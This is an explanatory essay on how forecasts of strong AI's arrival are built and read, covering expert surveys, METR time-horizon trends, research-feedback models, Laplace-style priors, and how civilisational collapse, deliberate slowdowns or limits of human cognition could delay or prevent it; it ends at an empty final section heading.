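# Forecasting when strong AI will arrive, and how civilisational collapse or the limits of human cognition could delay or prevent it

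## What a forecast of strong AI consists of

Strong artificial intelligence (strong AI) is a machine that matches people across the full range of intellectual work, including proving theorems, drafting contracts, planning experiments and running a business. It is also called human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Computer scientists have been guessing when it will arrive since the 1950s and have never come close to agreeing. Luke Muehlhauser's essay *When Will AI Be Created?*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, recounts a conversation from 2009 between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Yudkowsky expected a machine smart enough to improve itself within one to ten decades, while Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable.

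Most of the argument since then has been about how fast the technology improves. But strong AI could also come late, or never, for reasons that trends in computing would not reveal: civilisation might collapse before anyone builds it, or human minds might be unable to understand what they would have to build. Before allowing for either possibility, a forecaster has to be clear about which event the forecast dates, how the probability is spread over the years, and what the forecaster assumes about the world in the meantime.

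### The other meaning of the phrase

Philosophers often use "strong AI" differently, to mean the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things. John Searle gave the thesis that name in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) and argued against it with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. People outside think a native speaker wrote the replies, but the person in the room understands none of the messages. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

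Searle's Chinese room argument, whether or not it is right, doesn't affect forecasts of when strong AI will arrive. If the room could also write legal briefs, design experiments and do all the other mental work people do, it would be strong AI in the sense used here, even if nothing inside it understood the words.

Mixing up the two senses can distort a survey. At a 2006 conference called AI@50, participants said when computers would "simulate every aspect of human intelligence": 41% answered more than 50 years, and another 41% answered never. Muehlhauser's MIRI essay suggests that some of the second group took "every aspect" to include consciousness, and that a question about machines replacing people in almost all jobs would have drawn far fewer nevers. (Many of the participants were also college students, so the figure was a poor guide to expert opinion anyway.)

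### Milestones that sound alike

Even with consciousness set aside, "matches people" can be defined in many ways. In a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser gave one detailed definition. A machine would qualify if, for 95% of the occupations that the US government lists, it could do the job as well as the median paid worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human's cost. Someone worried about unemployment might prefer a threshold of 70% of occupations at human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might consider only a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and require 90th-percentile skill at any price. The forecast date depends on the definition, but most published forecasts don't include the one used.

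Three current milestones show how far apart the choices can be.

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken literally, this includes physical tasks such as wiring a house. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore whether anyone would use the machines.

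The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with proven records in forecasting tournaments), uses a definition of AGI that is looser in some ways and stricter in others. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in every primarily non-physical occupation the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much as the human. It must also be commercially available, which excludes systems that a laboratory keeps for its own use.

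The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, concentrates on a much narrower event. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than lose its AIs. Such a system might know nothing about fields outside AI research, such as contract law, but the group expects it to build more general successors. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) places it second in a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, which replaces a project's whole coding staff. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence follows. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the milestone closest to strong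 AI, though the group warns that its treatment of the step from research ability to general ability is very rough.

The researchers' survey gives 2047, LEAP's experts give 2050 and the AI Futures Project gives 2027, but only part of the gap is disagreement about AI, because the dates are for different milestones. A person could consistently accept all three by thinking that machines will take over AI research quickly but will need another twenty years to take over electrical work, or the last tenth of some profession.

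Shared names make this worse, because the initials HLMI have had at least three definitions. Grace and colleagues use them for AI that can do every task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses them for AI that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses them for AI that can do every cognitive task, which excludes physical work such as an electrician's.

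A definition can be too strict in some ways and too loose in others. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that this is true of the best-known AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The question requires general robotic skill, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date for years after machines can do most office work. But it doesn't test long projects or original scientific insight, so a machine could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

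### Reading a timeline

A timeline for strong AI is a probability distribution over years, so a forecaster who says only "2045" leaves out most of the forecast. The most convenient way to write down a timeline is as a cumulative curve, which gives for each year the chance that strong AI has arrived by the end of it. Here is an invented example.

| By the end of | Chance that strong AI has arrived |
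|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% |
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2029 | 18% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2035 | 40% |
| 2045 | 50% |
| 2070 | 70% |
| 2150 | 90% |
| Ever | 95% |

The median, the year by which arrival is 50% likely, is 2045. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2029, because the curve rises eight percentage points that year, more than in any other. The 80% interval runs from 2028, when the curve reaches 10%, to 2150, when it reaches 90%. The curve levels off at 95%, so strong AI has a 5% probability of never arriving.

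A forecaster can give 2029 as the most likely year and 2045 as the median because the late possibilities are spread thinly over many decades. No single late year is likely, but together the late years are as probable as the early ones. Real forecasts have this shape. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) modelled the arrival of a superhuman coder, and 2027 was one of the most likely years in every version of the model. With the estimates of one group of professional forecasters, though, the median was 2032. Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder, published by the AI Futures Project, gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, so the 10% date is five years before the median and the 90% date is more than fifty years after it.

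Researchers have to build such curves from very few survey answers. Grace and colleagues collected three points from each person. Some respondents gave the years by which they would put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The team then fitted a gamma curve, a standard choice for waiting times, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Because a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, it cannot represent a chance that strong AI never arrives. A respondent who doubts that strong AI is possible therefore looks the same as one who expects it in the very distant future.

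Other surveys have handled the doubters differently. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom questioned 35 people at a 2011 conference, and five of them leaned towards thinking that strong AI would never arrive. The medians that Muehlhauser's MIRI essay reports (2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50%, 2150 for 90%) come from the other thirty, so they describe only the expectations of people who think strong AI can be built.

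LEAP's method is cleaner. Panellists first gave the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year this would happen if it does. The median expert said 80% and 2050. Since the 2050 estimate is conditional, the overall chance by that year is about 80% × 50%, or 40%. The experts gave 2065 as their 75% year, which makes the overall chance about 60% by then, so it reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians of a panel do not multiply exactly. If a forecaster puts more than 10% on AGI never arriving, their cumulative probability never reaches 90%, so their 80% interval has no upper end.

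### What forecasters assume away

LEAP's 2050 forecast is conditional, meaning it holds only if something else is true. Most well-known timelines are also conditional, but the condition is less visible because it is in a clause of the forecasting question.

Sandberg and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that "no global catastrophe halts progress". Alexander Kruel, who interviewed experts by email from 2011, used the same words and added "beneficial political and economic development". The median estimate among the nineteen experts who gave him full numerical answers was 2035. Vincent Müller and Bostrom, and later Grace and colleagues, asked people to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption".

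By 2026 forecasters had a different interruption in mind, a deliberate slowdown of AI development. Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 forecast still grouped this with other interruptions, assuming no large-scale catastrophes such as nuclear war or a pandemic, no slowdowns by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious supply chain disruptions. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their supporting documents implied they had adjusted for political slowdowns, when some of them had been assuming there would be none. The AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would from then on describe progress "as fast as is technically feasible". The November update accordingly forecasts the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

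To get back from a conditional forecast to a plain one takes a single line of arithmetic:

chance by year *t* = (chance of no interruption × chance by *t* without one) + (chance of an interruption × chance by *t* despite one)

Suppose the invented table's 50% chance of strong AI by 2045 assumes no catastrophe, and its author sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe that stops research before 2045 and rules out strong AI by then. The overall chance is then 90% × 50%, or 45%. Now suppose the table instead assumes no deliberate slowdown, and the author thinks a slowdown is 40% likely and would halve the chance to 25%. The overall chance is then 60% × 50% plus 40% × 25%, or 40%. In this example, the slowdown lowers the chance more than the catastrophe does, despite being milder, because it is four times as likely.

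That may well be true of the real forecasts too. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in the same article that predicts the Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027, so their forecast describes what they expect if nobody takes their advice. The commentator Zvi observes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that collective action by laboratories or governments would lengthen the timelines. A reader who wants to know what will happen has to allow for that possibility.

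Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so this should happen no later than machines being able to do every task, but respondents forecast 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed, and Grace and colleagues mention expected disruption as one possible reason for the gap. By 80,000 Hours' account, respondents gave a 20% chance of automating all occupations by 2079, and at least a 50% chance of automating all tasks by then. Expected disruption is a poor explanation for that difference, because on its own it would require respondents to have thought a major disruption of science at least 60% likely by 2079. A more plausible explanation, which Grace and colleagues also offer, is that people became more cautious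 after working through specific jobs such as surgeon and truck driver.

LEAP's question, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it, has neither clause. Its 20% chance of no AGI before 2100 therefore has to cover catastrophe, a lasting ban, technical difficulty and the panel's failure to agree on whether AGI has arrived.

None of these clauses covers the possibility that building strong AI is beyond human understanding. Respondents who worry about that have presumably already allowed for it by giving a later date or a higher probability that strong AI never arrives, so a forecaster who adjusts for it again will count it twice.

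### Obstacles that delay and obstacles that prevent

Muehlhauser's 2013 essay was an early attempt to list what could make AI arrive sooner or later than forecast. Four of its eight disruptions would slow AI down: an end to the steady fall in the price of computing, the exhaustion of the easy discoveries, societal collapse, and disinclination, which means people coming to doubt that it is wise to build machines more powerful than themselves. The other four could speed it up: a breakthrough in understanding how the brain works, the enhancement of human intelligence, quantum computing (about which Muehlhauser was doubtful), and a sudden rise in the incentives to build AI. By 2016 Muehlhauser thought that this rise in incentives had arguably been under way when he wrote the list, as industry invested heavily in the field.

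The MIRI essay devotes one sentence to societal collapse, saying that political, economic, technological or natural disasters might cause one and that AI progress would essentially stall while it lasted. It does not say how long that might be. Its list does not include a limit on human understanding. The closest item is the exhaustion of easy discoveries, which makes further advances harder but not impossible.

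In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that there will be human-level AI within centuries "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as disasters or a shortage of resources. Others involve motives, since people may not want to build AI or may stop those who do. Chalmers thought motives were the more likely obstacle.

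Collapse is plainly a defeater in this sense, since it would block the use of a capacity that people have. Cognitive closure is the condition of a mind that by its nature cannot grasp the solution to some problem. It is not a defeater, because it would mean that people never had the capacity. It threatens the premise of Chalmers's argument, and peace and funding would not overcome it.

An obstacle that delays strong AI moves probability to later years on the curve without changing its final height, while one that prevents strong AI lowers the final height. More expensive computing and harder discoveries normally cause delay. Disinclination delays strong AI for as long as it lasts, and a permanent ban would prevent it. A collapse would delay strong AI if industry and science recovered, and prevent it if they never did or if nobody survived. Cognitive closure prevents strong AI only if building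 it requires the understanding that people lack; otherwise people may just need a slower route.

The risk of collapse builds up year by year, so it lowers the probability of strong AI slightly in a forecast centred on 2030 and much more in one centred on 2150. Closure is a fixed limit on human minds, so if it rules out strong AI, it does so at both dates.

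## Estimating the arrival date if nothing interrupts progress

If research continues without a collapse or a ban, a forecaster can estimate the arrival date by asking experts, extending a trend, modelling how research gets done, or counting how long people have tried and failed. Careful forecasters using these methods have reached dates decades apart, even when they made their forecasts in the same year.

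### Asking experts

The most useful recent survey is wave 8 of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, their median date was 2050, and they gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039. Without that assumption, their forecasts imply a chance of about 20% by 2039, roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median of 2047 on the same assumption.

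Although the same panellists expect AI to take a long time to meet LEAP's demanding definition of AGI, they expect it to matter a great deal before then. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked them to place AI in 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10.

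Older surveys polled large numbers of AI researchers. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts wrote to 4,271 people who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 738 of them (17%) answered. People who expect AI soon may have been more likely to reply. Epoch AI, another research group, fitted a curve to the results and got a 12% chance of human-level AI by 2030, 40% by 2050 and 74% by 2100, with a median of 2059. The next survey, by Grace and colleagues, gave a median of 2047.

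These surveys also revealed how much the wording matters. People who have to supply a probability for a fixed date tend to give later timelines than people who have to supply a year. The same researcher might name 2045 as the 50% year, yet give only a 30% chance when asked about the next twenty years. Both answers sound reasonable, but no single curve contains them both. Probably most respondents have no curve in mind and make up an answer when someone asks. Grace and colleagues pooled the two kinds of answer, so their 2047 depends partly on how many people got each version. (Asking about occupations instead of tasks, which moved the date to 2116, made a far bigger difference.)

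It is also unclear whether building AI makes someone good at forecasting when strong AI will arrive. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* compares asking AI researchers to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, since they know part of the subject but forecasting is a different activity. LEAP partly addresses this by including superforecasters. Their median is only three years earlier than the experts', which is mildly reassuring, though they earned their records mostly on short-term questions.

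### Extending a trend

The trend that forecasters extend most often comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring a model by its 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

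METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then makes six attempts at the same task. After repeating this for more than a hundred tasks, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results, which can be written as:

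chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *H* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the agent reaches 80% success only on tasks no longer than a quarter of *H*.

As Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. To extend the trend, count the doublings still needed and multiply by the doubling time:

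months to target = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours. Reaching that from 27 hours takes log₂(167/27), or 2.6 doublings, which is about 9.5 months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months.

The projected arrival date depends on the period used to calculate the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 196.5 days for the whole record since 2019.

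| Doubling time | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | September 2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 130.8 days (trend since 2023) | autumn 2027 | early 2029 |
| 196.5 days (trend since 2019) | spring 2028 | early 2030 |

Mistakes about the current horizon affect the arrival date less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while every variation left the doubling time within 10% of the original. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move the dates in the top row by a little over four months. The data cannot show whether the exponential trend will continue. METR finds that an exponential fits the record much better than a straight line, but the early part of an S-shaped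 curve also looks exponential, and nobody can tell from that part where the curve will level off.

Suppose the extrapolation is right, and in late 2028 a model has a horizon of a working year. Would that be strong AI?

An AI agent can't be relied on to complete tasks as long as its time horizon, because the horizon is the task length at which it succeeds only half the time. Its users couldn't fix this by running it again, because it can fail the same task every time. METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

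The tasks are also narrow, coming mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is only two years if it improves as fast as the fields METR measured. Other fields may improve more slowly, however. A separate Epoch AI analysis found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a model can practise almost without limit because a computer can check its answers automatically.

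Even within software, METR's tasks are less messy than real jobs. Each one is self-contained, so the fair comparison is with a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes other differences that METR lists: no task involves working with or against other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalise mistakes. These differences make a long time horizon closer to a necessary condition for replacing knowledge workers than a sufficient one. Witkin goes further and concludes that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace them. That is too strong, because a model that could not do METR's tasks would be unlikely to manage messier ones.

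OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence of how large the gap is. It estimates how often agents succeed at tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, less than a tenth of the horizon on METR's new tasks. If that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as assumed above, it would reach a working year in late 2029. The March figures give a horizon of about fifty minutes, which implies a doubling time of around five months between March and October. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year in late 2030.

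Progress looks much less dramatic if agents must succeed reliably. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from the companies' data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and argues that OpenAI's figure has grown far more slowly than the METR trend would suggest. The rough curves through OpenAI's numbers also show slow growth, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These curves are weak evidence because each is drawn through only two points, and researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some progress. So agents at OpenAI have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but only slightly better at nearly always finishing short ones, and strong AI needs both abilities.

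### Modelling the research itself

A trend line doesn't explain why AI improves, so it can't show what would happen if the causes changed. Models of AI research are attempts to explain the improvement.

The best-known older model is Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, from 2020. It forecasts transformative AI, which Karnofsky describes as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Such AI need not match people at everything. Cotra started by estimating the computation that went into producing human intelligence. According to Epoch AI's review, the estimates ran from about 10^24 operations, the low end for a brain's activity over one human lifetime, to 10^52, the high end for the whole of evolution. Other anchors used the size of the brain or the genome. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then projected how much computation a developer could afford, given cheaper chips,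 more efficient training methods and larger budgets. The forecast date is the year when affordable computation exceeds the requirement.

The range of possible dates can be wide. If affordable computation, adjusted for better methods, grew tenfold every two years, a developer would reach 10^52 fifty-six years after reaching 10^24. Cotra's weighted median was 2052, with an 8% chance by 2030. These estimates depend mostly on the weights, which rest on a judgement about which natural process is most like training a machine. The model also assumes that training methods improve at a pace that doesn't depend on who or what does the research.

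The AI Futures Model drops that last assumption. It represents the leading AI company as a loop:

1. Project the company's computing power and human workforce forward.
2. Multiply the computation used in training by the efficiency of the training methods. The product is called effective compute, and a method that needs half the computation doubles it.
3. Convert effective compute into skill at two jobs, writing code and choosing which experiments to run. The second skill is known as research taste.
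4. Combine both skills with the computing power available for experiments to get the speed of research. Faster coding helps less than proportionally, because experiments still have to wait for chips.
5. Use the research to improve the training methods, with each further improvement harder to find than the last, and return to step 2.

Lifland and colleagues run the loop many times with settings drawn from ranges that each of them considers plausible. The dates at which the runs pass a milestone form the timeline. In August they added a delay, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from a better method. The delay made very sudden takeoffs less likely.

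Forecasters must still estimate how much effective compute is enough for an Automated Coder, the AI that replaces a project's whole coding staff. The model originally used METR's horizons for this, but Lifland and colleagues came to see that as a serious weakness because it is unclear which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simplified version uses only three numbers, which Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in August: an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder.

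An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

Two of those numbers describe the present, and people disagree even about them. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 in an April survey, and Lifland and colleagues get a doubling time of about 3.5 months from such surveys. With those inputs, the date is May 2027. A METR study found an uplift as low as 1.04, though METR thought its method biased the figure downwards. With that uplift and a five-month doubling time, the date is spring 2030. So three years of the uncertainty come from not knowing how useful AI is to programmers now, or how fast that is changing.

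In August, the full model produced similar dates, with medians for the Automated Coder ranging from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland). METR then published a study of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was already speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. In response, the group tried several simpler extrapolations and kept only the runs of the full model that matched the new figure.

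| Method | Arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
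| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming better software alone can sustain runaway progress | some time in 2027 |
| Keep the AI Futures Model runs that show a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

All the authors concluded from these and their own judgement that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. They assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown in both forecasts.

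The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on evidence from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overrate their tools, or METR misjudged how much of the speed-up was due to AI, several of the dates would have to move later. Outsiders can't easily check for these errors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's study.

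Filtering the model's runs is also risky. When something happens to which a model gave a very low probability, the runs that match it are those with unusual settings. Those settings may be correct, or they may compensate for some part of the real process that the model lacks, in which case the runs will match November 2026 but give wrong answers after that. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. February 2027 is therefore the least trustworthy figure in the table, even though it comes from the most elaborate method. Zvi thinks the group's shift was in the right direction but still puts the chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

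### Counting the failures so far

Tom Davidson takes almost the opposite approach with his *semi-informative priors*. He sets aside everything about how AI works and asks what someone should expect if they know only how long people have been trying to build strong AI, how much effort they have put in, and that they have not succeeded yet.

Davidson adapted Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for the chance that the next trial succeeds, given the record so far. Treat each year of AI research as one trial. Let *f* be the chance of success that a sensible person would have given the very first trial, and let *n* be the number of failures since. Then:

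chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

Every failure lowers the estimate a little. Over the next *m* trials, the chance of at least one success works out as:

*m* / (1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's original rule sets *f* at one half. If AI research began in 1956, there had been about 70 years of failure by 2026, and the chance of success in the 24 years to 2050 is 24 / (2 + 70 + 23), or 25%. But nobody should have thought strong AI was 50% likely to appear in the field's first year. With *f* at 1 in 300, the chance is 24 / (300 + 70 + 23), or 6%, by 2050 and 17% by 2100.

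The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. AI research has grown so much that a year of work in the 2020s should arguably count for more than a year in the 1950s. If a trial is instead a 1% increase in all the research effort to date, a year in which the total grows by 15% contains fourteen trials, and strong AI looks more likely to come soon. The first-trial chance *f* has to be lower because each trial is smaller. Davidson combined several versions, some counting researchers and some counting computation. Karnofsky gives Davidson's central results as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

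Other forecasts based on historical patterns put the arrival at least as late. Epoch AI's review includes one that extrapolated the rate of important discoveries in AI, and one based on how often the world economy has switched to a much faster mode of growth. Both gave about an 8% chance of arrival by 2050.

All of these methods leave out the most relevant evidence, which is how capable AI has become. Davidson's formula counts a year in which AI cannot hold a conversation and a year in which it does half of a researcher's three-hour tasks equally, as one more year without strong AI. That simplification was defensible when nobody could tell how close the field was, but by late 2026 it ignores too much evidence for the 6% above to be anyone's final answer. The method is still useful for answering people who think any near date is absurd. Even someone who knew nothing about recent progress should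 give strong AI a few per cent chance of arriving within a couple of decades, so the evidence from trends and models doesn't have to overcome starting odds of a million to one against.

### Why 2027 and 2050 can come from the same year

The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for AI research alone, so its forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a fairer comparison with LEAP's 2050 date. Most of the gap remains, because the AI Futures Project gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's experts give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039.

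LEAP's thresholds account for some of the remaining difference. A system doesn't count if a laboratory keeps it to itself or if it costs ten times as much as a person. It must also excel in every primarily non-physical occupation, so the date depends on whichever occupation takes AI longest to master, and a majority of the panel then has to agree that all this has happened. These requirements could easily add several years. They probably wouldn't add twenty unless AI took much longer to master some occupations than others, and that would be a disagreement about what AI will be able to do and when.

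The experts also seem to have expected a sharp slowdown. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. That is 2.4 doublings in about four years, or one every twenty months. METR's estimate at the time was one about every four months. Three days before the survey closed, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, close to the 3.4 hours that the experts expected by the end of the year. A panel asked again in December 2026 might well give earlier dates for AGI. How much earlier is unclear, because experts who were wrong about software benchmarks could still be right that accountancy, law and management will take decades.

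The underlying disagreement is about feedback, meaning how far AI will speed up the research that improves it. Suppose strong AI is ten years away at the pace of progress before AI began to help. If AI doubles that pace and the pace then stays constant, strong AI takes five years. If the pace starts at double and keeps doubling every year, it takes a little over two. But suppose four of the ten years are work that AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for new chip factories or learning how a business runs in practice, and that this work has to come after the rest. Strong AI is then more than five years away, even with the pace of the other work doubling every year. People who agree on every measurement of today's models can still give dates decades apart if they disagree about how much of the remaining work AI cannot speed up.

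Research taste may be the most important potential bottleneck, because the AI Futures Project's forecast depends on AI acquiring it soon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task whose results can't be checked automatically, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But they rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

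Strong AI in 2027 is a serious possibility, but 2027 is not the likely date. Models still fall short wherever work calls for judgement, which supports a later date, such as 2050. The argument for 2027 is that they fall short by less each year, and that judgement about AI research is the only kind they need to acquire first. But for strong AI to arrive that soon, models' research judgement would have to keep improving quickly, the gains from using AI to do AI research would have to outweigh the bottlenecks, and skill at AI research would have to carry over to everything else, all within about a year.

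## Judging how far such estimates can be trusted

LEAP's forecast of 2050 and the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 both depend on judgement, even though the second is partly calculated with a model. Someone still had to decide how large a coding uplift is enough and how much of the remaining work AI can't speed up. A forecaster can assess how reliable such judgements are by asking whether people ever become good judges of this subject and by checking how earlier forecasts turned out.

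### When experts are reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgement fails, while Gary Klein studied why it works so well for fire commanders. When they compared their views in 2009, they expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the subject has regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice to learn them. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, because the infections have real early signs and the nurses had seen many sick infants. Stock pickers get plenty of practice but have no such patterns to learn, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that reliably predicted it.

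Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. Shanteau found expertise among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Auditors appeared on both lists. They may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing fraud, and Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal. An AI researcher could likewise be an excellent judge of which experiment to run next, where results come quickly, and have no special skill at predicting when strong AI will arrive.

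Strong AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can practise predicting it, and most forecasters have to wait decades for feedback. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared AI forecasting with a list of task features that research has linked to good or bad expert performance. The only feature that clearly favoured AI forecasting was that everyone expects some errors.

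They also separated "grind" from insight. People can predict fairly well how long a large but familiar job will take, such as finishing a video game, but nobody can say when a missing idea will turn up. MIRI's essay *When Will AI Be Created?* gives an example. In the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved within his audience's lifetimes, Fermat's last theorem within the lifetimes of some of them, and a certain result about transcendental numbers only after all of them had died. He had the order backwards. MIRI notes that the result about transcendental numbers was proved within a few years and Fermat's theorem in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis was still open when the essay appeared in 2013. A forecast that treats strong AI as a matter of more chips and more engineering therefore needs an argument that no essential idea is missing.

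Experts' confidence is little help in judging how far to trust their forecasts. Kahneman and Klein report that confidence depends largely on how well the pieces of evidence fit together, so people become too confident when weak pieces of evidence agree. A written model helps with a different problem, inconsistency. In one study they describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests, and a researcher then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time. That is a good reason to write an AI timeline down as a model, but its forecast can't yet be checked against the outcome, as the clinicians' diagnoses could.

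### What the old predictions show

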